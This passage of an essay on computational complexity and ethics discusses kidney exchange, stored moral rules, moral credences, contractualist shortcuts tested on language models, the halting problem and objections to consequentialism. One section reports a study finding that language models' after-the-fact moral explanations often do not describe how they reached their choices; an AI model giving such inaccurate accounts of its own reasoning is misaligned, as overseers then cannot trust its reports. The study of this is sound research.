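A machine can search far more options if people agree beforehand on a narrow measure of welfare, as kidney exchange programmes do when they count transplants. But the measure may leave out something important. Awad, Levine and colleagues point out in *Computational ethics* that several sets of exchanges can produce the same number of transplants for different patients. An algorithm that prioritised healthier patients could disadvantage poorer ones, who are more likely to have other illnesses, and this would not show up in the total number of transplants.

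### Rules as stored results

Anderson and colleagues moved on from Jeremy's theory because it could recommend killing one person to save five, not because of computing time. One of their later programs, MedEthEx, advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It scores how well each option prevents harm, improves the patient's life and respects the patient's choice, which allows 18 possible cases. The program learned a rule from ethicists' verdicts on four of these cases, and the rule also covered the other 14.

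A rule of this kind stores the results of earlier thinking, as does the best policy for the village pump. The coordinator works out 48 values once, and afterwards she only has to remember to repair the pump whenever it is worn, except in the last week.

Stenseke and Balkenius measured how much a stored rule can save. They simulated a world with ten situations, each with a fixed set of actions. The actions had fixed values, drawn at random between −40 and +40, which a program could learn only by trying them. Three programs each made 300 decisions:

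- ConsExplore tries every action in a situation, then compares all their values whenever the situation comes up.
- ConsExploit takes the first action it finds with a positive value.
- ConsExploreDeo finds the best action as ConsExplore does, then stores it as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y".

ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but settled for worse actions. ConsExploreDeo reached the same values as ConsExplore at a twentieth of the cost.

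Most of this saving comes from repetition, and the rule would save nothing if every decision concerned a new situation. With 300 decisions and ten situations, each situation comes up about thirty times. If it has twenty actions, comparing them all on every visit takes $30 \times 20 = 600$ steps, while comparing them on the first visit and looking up the answer on the other 29 takes $20 + 29 = 49$.

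The experiment shows the benefit of memory in an unchanging world more than a difference between moral theories. ConsExplore keeps comparing the same stored numbers and getting the same answer, which an ordinary consequentialist program could store. Both programs record an action's value only the first time they try the action, so neither would detect a later fall in its true value from 35 to −35. They also have to perform even the worst actions to learn their values. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend this kind of exploration only when time matters little and no action would be devastating.

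Stenseke argues that a rule is quick to use because someone reasoned it out earlier, a machine learned it from many examples, or people already had the moral knowledge it contains. Otherwise, its users are trusting that what worked before will work again, even though a better rule might exist.

### Giving less weight to hurried calculations

A machine could also use both rules and calculation, and give the calculation less weight when it has little time. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, develop this idea using moral credences, which are degrees of confidence in different ethical theories. In their paper, each credence represents the share of people in a society who favour that theory.

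One example is FROBO, an imaginary firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. One room contains an unconscious patient, and another contains insulin that many people will need if the blockade continues. FROBO can save only one room. If it follows a rule to help whoever is in immediate danger, it saves the patient. If it makes a hurried utilitarian calculation, it predicts a long blockade and chooses the insulin, although a longer analysis would have shown that the blockade would probably end soon.

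FROBO starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the rule. In one version of the method, Szabo and Modgil cap the credence in utilitarianism at 0.1 for the insulin room, because the forecast there is unreliable. They then rescale the two credences to 0.2 and 0.8 so that they add up to 1. For the patient's room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Saving the insulin scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under the rule, while saving the patient scores 0 under utilitarianism and 3 under the rule. FROBO multiplies each score by the matching credence and adds up the results for each option.

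| Adjustment | Insulin | Patient | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.2 | Patient |
| Cap on utilitarianism for limited time | 0.2 | 1.2 | Patient |
| The same cap, plus a cap of 0.1 on the rule for novelty | 0.5 | 0.43 | Insulin |

FROBO would have saved the patient in this example even without the adjustment. The last row extends the example. Szabo and Modgil say that rules deserve less trust in unexpected situations, and a hospital fire during a blockade is surely one. If novelty also caps the credence in the rule at 0.1 for both rooms, FROBO saves the insulin. The situations that leave the least time for calculation may also be the ones for which nobody has prepared a good rule.

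The method can even choose an action that every theory ranks lower. In another version of the example, FROBO divides its confidence between two forms of utilitarianism. Both score the insulin above the patient, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3. FROBO's credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room. The weighted totals are therefore 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so FROBO saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They don't think it is necessarily a fault.

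It is hard to see why FROBO should save the patient when neither theory recommends it. The problem is treating an uncertain forecast as a reason to doubt a moral theory. A utilitarian can instead account for the uncertainty in the probabilities. Suppose the insulin would save twenty people if the blockade lasts and nobody otherwise, while going to the other room would certainly save the patient. Saving the insulin is better only if the probability that the blockade lasts is above one in twenty. A hurried robot may estimate that probability badly, but that does not affect whether welfare is what matters.

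Szabo and Modgil assume that rules are quick to apply and utilitarian evaluation is slow, though they acknowledge that the first assumption is contested. That assumption is most likely to hold when someone has already decided which acts are wrong and the machine only has to check whether a finished plan includes any of them.

### Matching the method to the case

A machine could decide case by case whether to follow a rule or calculate, instead of changing how much weight it gives each theory. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose this for contractualism, which they define by what the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. They suggest that other approaches, including utilitarianism, could use similar shortcuts.

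Contractualism also faces the computational problem. In one formulation, Levine and colleagues define the ideal agreement as the one that maximises the product of everyone's gains over having no agreement. This product welfare function is NP-hard to maximise.

The machine therefore approximates the ideal. The most expensive method is to bring the people together to negotiate. Cheaper methods include simulating the negotiation, asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and applying a stored rule. The machine should choose the method $m$ that maximises

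$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement that the method produces, $\Delta u_i$ is person $i$'s gain from it, and $C$ is the cost of using the method.

Subtracting a penalty for computation from the product of people's well-being makes the choice of method depend on the units. Doubling the scale used for one person's well-being doubles the product but leaves the penalty the same, so a method that seemed to need too much computation can now seem worthwhile. Ranking methods by the product alone avoids this problem. The machine also needs to predict how well each method would do before using it, which is another metareasoning problem.

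Levine and colleagues tested a simpler version on four language models. They wrote 240 cases for AI agents, such as deciding whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the 120 easy cases, only the rule-breaker would gain much. They used separate prompts to tell the models to follow rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between these methods based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

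Models that followed rules used little text but often gave the wrong answer in hard cases. Those that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but used the most text. Models that chose their own method came in between. They usually followed rules in easy cases and simulated a negotiation more often in hard ones.

The accuracy figures should be interpreted with caution because Levine and colleagues decided the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal that the negotiation prompt asks models to approximate. The experiment shows that a prompt can make a model put more effort into harder cases, but not that negotiation gives morally better answers.

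Simulating a negotiation only in hard cases can greatly reduce computation if hard cases are rare. Suppose a rule takes 1 unit of computation, a simulated negotiation takes 20, and one case in twenty is hard. Simulating a negotiation every time takes 20 units per case. Doing so only in hard cases takes an average of $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 20 = 1.95$ units per case, plus the computation needed to identify the hard cases. If the machine misses a hard case, it applies the wrong rule without any warning.

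### Moving the cost into training

In the same experiment, models that answered yes or no without explaining their reasoning were reasonably accurate while using very little computation, though they were less accurate in hard cases. They could do this because most of the computation had already taken place during training.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The arithmetic per token depends mainly on the model's size and hardly at all on how many options the question involves. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications per token, so a thousand-token answer takes about $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations. Checking all $10^{30}$ allocations of thirty supplies among ten households would take at least $5 \times 10^{15}$ times as many. The model must therefore be relying on learned patterns,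 unless it finds a shortcut or runs a separate program.

Learning has costs of its own. Stenseke distinguishes the number of steps needed to answer a question from the number needed for training and the number of examples required. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced a theory that gives a sufficient number of examples. If the correct rule is one of $|H|$ possible rules, and a learner picks any rule that fits all the examples, then

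$$n = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

examples are enough to keep the error rate on new cases at or below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

Suppose the coordinator wants a rule for when to evacuate a village, based on thirty yes/no features such as whether the river is high. If the rule requires some features to be present and others to be absent, and ignores the rest, there are $3^{30}$ possible rules. About 3,600 examples are enough to learn one with an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence. If the rule could be anything at all, the same formula gives 74 billion examples, about seventy times the number of possible situations, so learning from examples would save nothing over working out the answer to each situation separately.

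Someone also has to supply the correct answer for each example, which may mean solving the original problem 3,600 times. Finding a rule that fits the examples can be NP-hard too, even for some simple kinds of rule. But Stenseke acknowledges that modern machine learning works much better than these theorems suggest, and that theorists can't fully explain why.

### Whether the explanations describe a calculation

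A language model may defend a choice by citing its consequences without having calculated them. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups. In one condition the models reasoned before deciding, and in the other they explained their decision afterwards. Another model sorted their reasons into eight consequentialist and eight deontological types.

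| | Reasons before deciding | Reasons after deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of consequentialist reasons minus share of deontological reasons | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Tendency to save the larger group (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Models that explained their choices afterwards gave more consequentialist reasons than models that reasoned first, but saved the larger group less often. If those reasons described a calculation of how many lives each choice would save, we would expect these models to save the larger group more often. Reasons given before a decision also matched the choices more closely. For example, models that gave more weight to the number of lives in their reasoning tended to save larger groups.

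This suggests that many of the later explanations are justifications for choices the models had made in some other way. The evidence is indirect, though, because the correlations compare whole models, not individual answers, and Samway and colleagues say they can't establish causation. Their categories are also rough. For example, they class saving the person who has contributed most in the past as consequentialist, although past contributions aren't consequences of the choice.

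Six of the models had extra training in working through problems before answering. All six saved the larger group more often than the most similar ordinary models. The figure rose from 0.58 to 0.87 for one small model but only from 0.94 to 0.96 for a large one. Because the models in each pair also differed in their training, longer reasoning may not be the only cause.

Comparing one life with five takes almost no calculation. A harder test would use a problem in which effects interact, such as allocating the fridge and the generator. Researchers could change only the value of having both items together and see whether the model's choice changed when it should.

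### Unfamiliar cases

Valiant's guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. A rule that is wrong in at most 1% of ordinary floods could be wrong in every flood that follows an earthquake, when the bridges on the evacuation route may be down. A calculation could account for the broken bridges if its model included them, but the rule can't unless they were among the thirty features.

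More training examples help only if they include relevant cases. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible world. Learning works because the real world has regularities and the designer has built suitable assumptions about them into the method. Those assumptions may fail in an unfamiliar case.

Levine and colleagues want a machine to fall back on simulated negotiation when a rule no longer suits the circumstances. For example, a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles may have no purpose once the emergency is over. Simulating a negotiation helps only if the machine recognises that the circumstances have changed. A language model that does this also relies on what it learned in training, so it may misjudge what people would accept for the same reasons that the rule is wrong.

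### The halting problem

Some writers draw much stronger conclusions from the theory of computation. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that machines that infer moral principles from data can't be moral agents because of the halting problem. This is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for all programs and inputs.

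Passamonti imagines a drone on its way to bomb an airbase. It has learned to destroy military targets, minimise harm to civilians and respect international law. When civilians suddenly gather near the target, the drone has to reconsider. If its calculation never ends, the drone carries on with the attack without having decided to. By Turing's theorem, no "Moral Checking Machine" could tell in advance whether every such calculation will end. Passamonti concludes that nobody can guarantee the drone will always reach a decision, and that without this guarantee it isn't a moral agent.

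Turing's theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because it only rules out a single method that works for all programs. Engineers can often prove that a particular program stops. Jeremy, for instance, always stops after one multiplication for each person and action. A typical neural network also stops, because it performs a fixed number of operations for each output. A limit on the number of tokens ensures that a language model stops.

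The drone's designer can also add a timer that cancels the attack if the calculation hasn't finished within two seconds. Whether a program will stop within a given time is decidable, because one can run it for that long and see. This is the relevant question for moral agency, since Passamonti's definition requires decisions within the time available. The drone in the example attacks by default only because its designer programmed it that way.

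Passamonti also assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, but people sometimes freeze or run out of time. Passamonti concedes that many of the drone's decisions may be computable, and objects only that nobody can be certain of this in advance.

A timer guarantees a decision, but not necessarily a good one. A more serious difficulty comes from a later theorem by Henry Gordon Rice, which implies that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it would ever recommend a forbidden act. Engineers can respond by using only programs simple enough to check. They can inspect all 24 entries of the pump policy, but they can't inspect a large language model's response to every possible input.

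### Perfect moral machines

Stenseke argues more broadly that "perfect moral machines are impossible", drawing on many of the hardness results for combining actions, predicting effects, planning, dealing with other agents and learning.

Stenseke gives two conditions for this conclusion, that P and NP are different and that the extended Church–Turing thesis is false. The thesis states that an ordinary computer can simulate any physical computing device with at most a polynomial slowdown. The second condition looks like a slip, because the argument requires the thesis to be true, or at least requires that no physical device can solve NP-hard problems quickly. If some unusual device could, results about ordinary computers wouldn't show that perfect machines are impossible.

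If P and NP are different, any machine that always answers in polynomial time must fail to find the best option in infinitely many instances of an NP-hard welfare problem. If it failed in only finitely many, its designer could add a table of the right answers for those instances. The machine would then solve every instance in polynomial time, which would make P equal to NP.

These failures may still be rare, or occur only in instances far larger than any the machine will meet. No instance makes every machine fail, because a designer could work out the answer to any one instance beforehand and store it. We therefore can't infer from the theorem that a machine will fail in a particular emergency, or how much welfare would be lost if it did.

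Stenseke advises developers to aim for the best results they can get with limited resources, and to judge machines in the settings where they will work, since a robot in a classroom and a car in fast traffic need different abilities. A self-driving car's sensors and training may matter much more than the theoretical complexity of its moral choices.

The argument also does not show that machines must choose worse than people. No known chess program plays perfectly, but the best ones beat every human player. If a computer could simulate a human brain with only a polynomial slowdown, the same theorem would apply to people, who also have to answer in a reasonable time. People may still choose better in unfamiliar cases, where they may notice something that the machine's designer left out. Machines have the advantage when there are many options and a clear measure of welfare. A doctor who matches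 kidney donors by hand faces the same NP-hard problem as the program, but can examine far fewer combinations.

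## Whether intractability counts against consequentialism

A doctor who can't find the best set of kidney exchanges still has to choose one. If consequentialism requires the best set, it seems to demand something she can't do. One argument against the theory runs as follows:

1. A person ought to perform the action with the best expected consequences.
2. A person ought to do something only if she can do it.
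3. In many situations, nobody can work out which action has the best expected consequences.
4. So in those situations nobody ought to perform that action, and premise 1 is false.

Intractability shows that consequentialism is false only if a person who can't identify the best action also can't perform it. On a milder version of the argument, which drops this assumption, consequentialism may be true but is useless, because a moral theory should tell people what to do and nobody can calculate which action is best.

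### Criterion and procedure

The usual reply is that consequentialism is a criterion of rightness, not a decision procedure. It states what makes an action right. Helsgaun's route through Sweden, for example, was the shortest one for more than a year before anyone proved it. Likewise, an action can have the best consequences even if nobody can show that it does.

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argues that critics who point to the difficulty of applying the theory confuse a standard of rightness with a procedure for making decisions. Henry Sidgwick had made a similar point in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), where he wrote that people need not consciously aim at the end that supplies the standard of rightness, since they may produce more happiness by acting from other motives. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls views of this kind indirect utilitarianism and associates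 them with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton.

John Stuart Mill gives a slightly different reply in *Utilitarianism* to the complaint that people have no time to calculate before they act. He answers that humanity has had its whole past to learn what actions tend to lead to. Mill writes that nobody denies that navigation depends on astronomy "because sailors cannot wait to calculate the Nautical Almanack". They go to sea with the tables already worked out.

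Bales's distinction would hold even if nobody ever did the calculation, while Mill claims that people have already done much of it. His claim is plausible for lying and theft, which people have seen many times, but less so for new combinations of actions. The almanac works because every ship needs the same few facts about the sky, but a table covering every combination of sixty yes/no decisions would need about $10^{18}$ rows. People therefore have to compress their experience into short rules, which will sometimes recommend the wrong action.

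A critic can accept the distinction and still ask what use the criterion is. Lingamneni (2013), in *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality*, argues that if P and NP differ, a principle of rational decision must take only polynomial time to follow. If the exponential time hypothesis is true, a principle that requires solving satisfiability problems gives no real guidance beyond a definition of "best" and an instruction to choose it, because in the worst case the agent has to search through every possibility.

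The second condition lost its support when AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The refutation didn't make any moral theory more helpful, which suggests that the growth rate of worst-case computation is a poor measure of how well a theory guides action. Lingamneni defends the focus on worst cases on the grounds that a malicious opponent could pick exactly the problems on which a person's usual methods fail. That is a real danger in betting or bargaining, but floods and earthquakes involve no such opponent.

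A criterion can also guide people who never find the best action. Suppose one district takes its injured to hospital in order of arrival and saves 60 out of 100 on average, while a similar district takes them in order of urgency and saves 68. The first district's coordinator has good reason to copy the second, although nobody knows the most that anyone could have saved. If she insisted on the best possible procedure, she would face another search, this time over procedures.

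Some consequentialists reject the first premise. Alastair Norcross defends scalar utilitarianism, which ranks actions as better or worse without obliging anyone to perform the best one. This removes the need to search for the best action, but comparing even two actions can require a hard prediction. The view also gives no answer to people who want to know how much morality requires of them.

### The safe

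In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) uses the second premise, that "ought" implies "can", to attack more directly the view that people ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. She points out that she can't beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, although she can make each move in at least one sequence that would beat him. She argues that people can't produce the best consequences for the same reason, so it isn't true that they ought to.

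Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, examines this argument and a reply by Erik Carlson, who compares producing the best consequences to opening a safe with a ten-digit combination. A person who doesn't know the combination can still dial any ten digits, including the right ones, so Carlson thinks she can open the safe. Howard-Snyder thinks that being able to do something also requires that trying would make success likely, and a single attempt at the safe has a one in ten billion chance of success.

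Ordinary usage favours Howard-Snyder. Anyone who can type can press the keys that would produce an article explaining how to cure AIDS. Andrić argues that if this made people able to write the article, common-sense morality would require them to write it, and it doesn't. Producing the article by luck wouldn't show that they were able to write it. Southwood and Wiens argue in *"Actual" does not imply "feasible"* that something people achieved may not have been feasible, because they may have achieved it by a fluke.

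Andrić nevertheless thinks Howard-Snyder's argument fails. Consequentialism states a condition for an action to be obligatory, which applies only to actions the person can perform. If opening the safe would have the best consequences, her duty is to dial 448-961-5237, which she can do. She has no further duty to "produce the best consequences". Howard-Snyder objects that this turns the theory into a huge list of unrelated duties, such as dialling a number or taking two steps to the left. Andrić replies that the general formula explains what these duties have in common.

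This makes the theory consistent with the principle, but it doesn't help the person at the safe, who still has a duty she can fulfil only by luck. Andrić agrees that this is a serious problem, and argues in a later chapter that the considerations that make "ought implies can" attractive count against objective consequentialism even in such cases. A consequentialist can reply that dialling the wrong number is wrong but blameless. Whether that reply is acceptable depends on whether "wrong" should describe how an action compares with the alternatives or what we can fairly demand of someone.

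Complexity theory concerns problems that a person has enough information to solve but may not have time to solve. Suppose a safe has the number 1,022,117 printed on its door, with a note explaining that the combination consists of the number's two prime factors. If someone tries each prime number in turn, she finds 1,009 on the 169th division, and dividing by it gives 1,013. At ten seconds per division, this takes 28 minutes. She can open the safe if she has an hour but not if she has one minute and no calculator. If the number had a thousand digits and both factors were enormous, no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find them in her lifetime.

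In this sense, what people can do depends on their time, equipment and training. A hardness theorem therefore can't establish the third premise by itself, because no single instance is hard for every method. To show that someone can't find the best action in a particular emergency, one has to consider the methods she knows and the time she has. This is often easy, as with a doctor who has ten thousand kidney patients and only pencil and paper.

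A consequentialist could respond by requiring only the best action that the person could reliably find. Duties would then vary with ability, so a coordinator with a laptop would have to do more good than one without. People might also escape duties by staying ignorant. Howard-Snyder's answer to a related worry is that inability doesn't excuse people if it results from their own failings. This seems right, but it means consequentialists also have to decide how much skill people should have acquired.

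### Feldman's objection

So far, "the best action" has mostly meant the one with the best actual consequences. Many consequentialists have moved to expected consequences, partly to make their theory usable. In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006), the philosopher Fred Feldman argues that this move makes the theory even harder to use.

Feldman uses a case from Frank Jackson. Dr. Jill has three possible treatments for her patient, John. Treatment B would cure him but cause unpleasant side effects. One of A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she doesn't know which is which.

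| Choice | Possible values | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| Treatment B | +75 | +75 |
| Treatment C | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| No treatment | −50 | −50 |

If rightness depends on actual consequences, the right choice is A or C, and she can't tell which. B has the highest expected welfare, and most people would advise her to choose it.

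Feldman objects that this works only because the example supplies the whole table. To do the same in a real case, Dr. Jill would have to list every alternative and every possible outcome of each, give each outcome a value and a probability, multiply the two, add up the results for each alternative, and compare the totals. At least 24,000 drugs were available on prescription in the United States, which makes about 288 million possible pairs. Feldman takes an outcome to be a complete way the world might go. In one, the patient recovers and conceives a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Dr. Jill has no idea what value or probability to give this outcome, and Feldman thinks that in most such cases she doesn't even have a rough opinion she could write down. Finding the action with the best actual consequences was already daunting, and Feldman calls finding the one with the best expected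 consequences "double-daunting".

Arithmetic is a small part of this burden. With a million alternatives and a thousand outcomes each, Dr. Jill would need to do a billion multiplications. At one a second, they would take her 32 years, but a computer could do them in a few seconds. Obtaining the billion values and billion probabilities to multiply would be much harder. The number of alternatives would also become an obstacle once she considered larger combinations of drugs.

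The philosopher J. J. C. Smart conceded that people must often rely on rough estimates. Feldman replies that someone who believes in actual utility can make rough guesses too, so switching to expected utility gains nothing. But the two kinds of guess can lead to different actions. If Dr. Jill guesses which treatment will turn out best, she will choose A or C, because she knows it isn't B, and she will have an even chance of killing her patient. If she roughly estimates expected welfare, she will choose B. She doesn't need an exact probability, because A has a higher expected value than B only if its chance of curing him is above 87.5%. Expected welfare is therefore more usable than Feldman allows when there are only a few serious options and one is clearly better.

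Another suggestion is that expected welfare determines whether a person deserves blame. In Feldman's first counterexample, a drunk doctor botches the calculation, grabs a bottle at random and happens to prescribe the drug with the highest expected utility. In his second, a careful doctor checks the calculation twice but picks the wrong drug because solar radiation has disturbed the calculator. The suggestion implies that only the second doctor deserves blame. Feldman thinks that, depending on the situation, people can avoid blame by asking an expert, following conventional morality, or flipping a coin if the stakes are small and they know very little. Calculating expected utility is sensible when there are few alternatives, good records and plenty of time.

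### Cluelessness

Feldman's story about the patient's child belongs to a debate about cluelessness, the problem that people have no idea what most consequences of their actions will be. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Hitler is one of her descendants, many generations later. Sparing her seemed obviously good, and no evidence available at the time could have suggested otherwise.

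In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves separates two versions of the problem. In the simple version, an unforeseeable disaster is no more likely after one action than after the other, so such possibilities cancel out when actions are judged by expected welfare. The complex version arises when people have some evidence of large indirect effects but can't tell how to weigh it. Saving children's lives, for example, may change the size of a population, with both good and bad results. Judging actions by expected welfare helps much less with this version.

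Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, raises the further difficulty that there may be no fact about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose a man helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. If he had gone to the pub, later coin tosses and conceptions would have turned out differently, but according to Hájek, it isn't true of any particular child that he or she would have been conceived. Even if the laws of nature are deterministic, "going to the pub" doesn't specify the millisecond of his arrival, and a tiny difference could change who is born. If so, there is no definite total of welfare that the trip to the pub would have produced. Hájek considers probabilities as one way to rescue consequentialism, since an untossed coin still has a chance of landing heads.

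These difficulties differ from a shortage of computing power, though all three can leave a person not knowing what to do.

| What is missing | Example | Would more evidence help? | Would more computing help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The safe with an unknown combination | Yes | No |
| Computation | The safe with the number on its door | Not necessary | Yes |
| A fact | The winner of a lottery that nobody held | No | No |

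Real forecasts are often short of both evidence and computing power. A flood model may need more river gauges as well as a faster computer. But the two shortages have different remedies, and an argument about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### Logical omniscience

Standard expected-utility theory describes people who lack evidence well, but it has trouble describing people who haven't worked out what their evidence implies. It requires a person's probabilities to be consistent, so she must give every logical truth a probability of 1, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. The rules of arithmetic imply that 1,022,117 equals 1,009 times 1,013, so if she knows what is printed on the door, she must already be certain of the combination.

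The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, noted in 1967 that complying fully with it would require someone betting on a distant digit of π to calculate that digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

Suppose we change Dr. Jill's case so that she has John's test results and a published formula that together determine whether A or C would cure him. Working out the answer takes a month, and John needs treatment today. She should surely still choose B. But a logically omniscient doctor with the same evidence would be certain of the answer. If it is A, then on the standard theory of expected welfare A has an expected value of 100 and B is the wrong choice. When people lack only computation, this theory requires the same choice as the theory of actual welfare, so switching from actual to expected welfare doesn't help.

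We could say that Dr. Jill's probability for each treatment is really one half, because that is how confident she is. People usually estimate the value of a calculation this way, treating its result as if it were new evidence. The approach is sensible, but the standard axioms don't justify it, and theorists need other rules to decide which uncertainties about logic are reasonable.

Daniel Garber allows an agent to be ignorant of some logical truths, but Lingamneni objects that this doesn't settle which ones a rational person must know. Taken to the extreme, Garber's view would excuse someone who didn't realise that a statement is either true or false. Isaac Levi keeps logical omniscience as an ideal that people are obliged to approach through training, therapy and "prosthetic devices", which could include computers. Lingamneni replies that people can state in minutes some problems that no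 device could be sure to solve before the end of the universe. This reply also relied on the exponential time hypothesis, though a running time that grows slightly more slowly than an exponential can still be far too long.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. No efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from these probabilities while risking only a limited loss. But the algorithm is far too slow to use and its guarantees concern the long run, so it wouldn't help Dr. Jill set her probabilities this afternoon.

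### First aid and tractability

In his 1986 lecture *The Moral First Aid Manual*, Daniel Dennett argued that no ethical theory can serve as a procedure for making decisions in real time, and that philosophers should think more about what people can do instead. In one of his examples, a philosophy department offers a fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country and receives 250,000 applications, too many to evaluate before the deadline. The department would probably eliminate most of them with a few quick and rather unfair tests, perhaps draw lots among the rest, and read a small number carefully.

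At fifteen minutes each, reading every application would take 62,500 hours, or about 31 years of full-time work. Reading a hundred chosen at random would take 25 hours. There is a 63% chance that at least one of these comes from the top 1% of applicants, and a 99.4% chance that at least one comes from the top 5%. The department almost certainly won't find the best student, but if its readers can recognise quality, it will probably find a very good one.

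Dennett adds that people need something to end their deliberations, since they can always think of another consideration. He uses the term "conversation-stoppers" for remarks that usually end a discussion, such as "But that would be murder." They work only if people don't ask each time whether the rule behind them is justified. A consequentialist can accept this as an account of good decision-making, but must still choose which conversation-stoppers to adopt, because "But we have always done it this way" also ends discussions.

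Stenseke generalises the concern about computing limits into the moral tractability thesis, which has a psychological and an ethical part. The psychological part is that the processes behind human moral behaviour must be tractable, because brains have limited resources. The ethical part is that if a theory is meant to guide people, the problems they have to solve to follow it should be tractable given their resources, and a theory that fails this test needs revision. Stenseke presents this standard as a computational counterpart of "ought implies can" and compares it with the philosopher Owen Flanagan's principle that a moral ideal should be psychologically possible for creatures like us.

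Stenseke counts more problems as tractable than those solvable in polynomial time. He includes fixed-parameter tractable problems, where the running time may grow exponentially in one feature of the problem as long as it is polynomial in the overall size. If a coordinator has a thousand possible actions but only five of them interact, she can try all 32 combinations of those five and decide about each of the others separately. With fifty interacting actions, she would have about $10^{15}$ combinations to try.

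The thesis is also useful for judging people. When someone acts badly, we can ask whether she could have made a better decision with the time, memory and knowledge she had. If so, she may deserve blame.

The thesis applies to an ethical theory only as far as the theory aims to guide action, so someone who defends consequentialism purely as a criterion of rightness can accept it without changing anything. Stenseke also acknowledges that there is no agreed computational model of the brain and that the analysis leaves out the emotions, relationships and institutions involved in moral life. We therefore can't yet use the thesis to determine which problems are too hard for people. It does rule out recommending exact maximisation as an everyday method while dismissing the computation this requires as irrelevant to what makes actions right.

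### Whether rival theories escape

If the objection defeats consequentialism, it may defeat other theories too. Justifying a rule against lying can take a lot of thought, and so can recognising that a statement would be a lie, though the rule is easy to follow once both are done. Rule consequentialism, which judges actions by the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them, requires a forecast for every possible code of rules, and thirty optional rules make about a billion codes. In the announcement of a talk for Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2024), Andrić notes that philosophers have hardly explored whether rule consequentialism is compatible with "ought implies can".

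Theories based on rights also depend on facts that people may not know. In an example from Andrić, someone who has no reason to expect anyone behind a door opens it and hurts a person on the other side. If morality forbids actions that in fact violate rights, she had a duty not to open the door, although she couldn't have known it.

Even keeping promises can be computationally hard. Suppose the coordinator has made hundreds of promises, each of which she can keep by doing any one of three things, such as opening the north road, sending the doctor on Monday or keeping the school closed. Some of these alternatives conflict, because she can't both open and close the same road. Deciding whether she can keep every promise is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. She could have avoided this by making fewer promises. People with duties of this kind therefore have an advantage over a consequentialist,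 who doesn't choose how many people need help.

Most rival theories also include some duty to prevent harm, which requires prediction. *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* uses such a duty to argue against longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the effects of their actions on the distant future. It argues from the principles that we ought to make sacrifices to prevent a possible event if it would be bad enough, but shouldn't make sacrifices to prevent something that can't happen. To apply both principles, we have to decide whether the event's probability is above zero. This is NP-hard in a Bayesian network, so if P and NP differ, no efficient method can always determine what we ought to do.

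This matters more when the possible harm is greater. Suppose building a levee would reduce welfare as much as one death would, and the levee would prevent a flood that would kill 10,000 people. It is worth building only if the flood's probability is above 1 in 10,000. About 30,000 simulation runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one flood if its probability is exactly 1 in 10,000. If eight billion people could die, the threshold falls to 1 in 8 billion, and a 95% chance of seeing a flood that likely takes about 24 billion runs. If the harm has no upper limit, any probability above zero could matter, and sampling can't show that a probability is exactly zero. The argument is therefore strongest against people who think tiny chances of enormous harm should decide what we do. It has much less force against an ordinary duty to prevent floods, whoever accepts it.

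A theory with only prohibitions could avoid most of the difficulty, since the coordinator could always comply by leaving the supplies in the warehouse. Most non-consequentialists would add a duty to help, but they can require reasonable help rather than the most help possible. The objection is therefore weaker against them than against a consequentialist who insists on the maximum, though they still have to explain how much help is reasonable.

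### Choosing a procedure for a machine

A philosopher can defend a criterion of rightness without saying how people should decide, but someone who builds a machine must also give it a decision procedure. The builder can use the criterion to judge procedures by their results, but must also decide whether the machine should ever abandon its procedure when another action appears to have better consequences.

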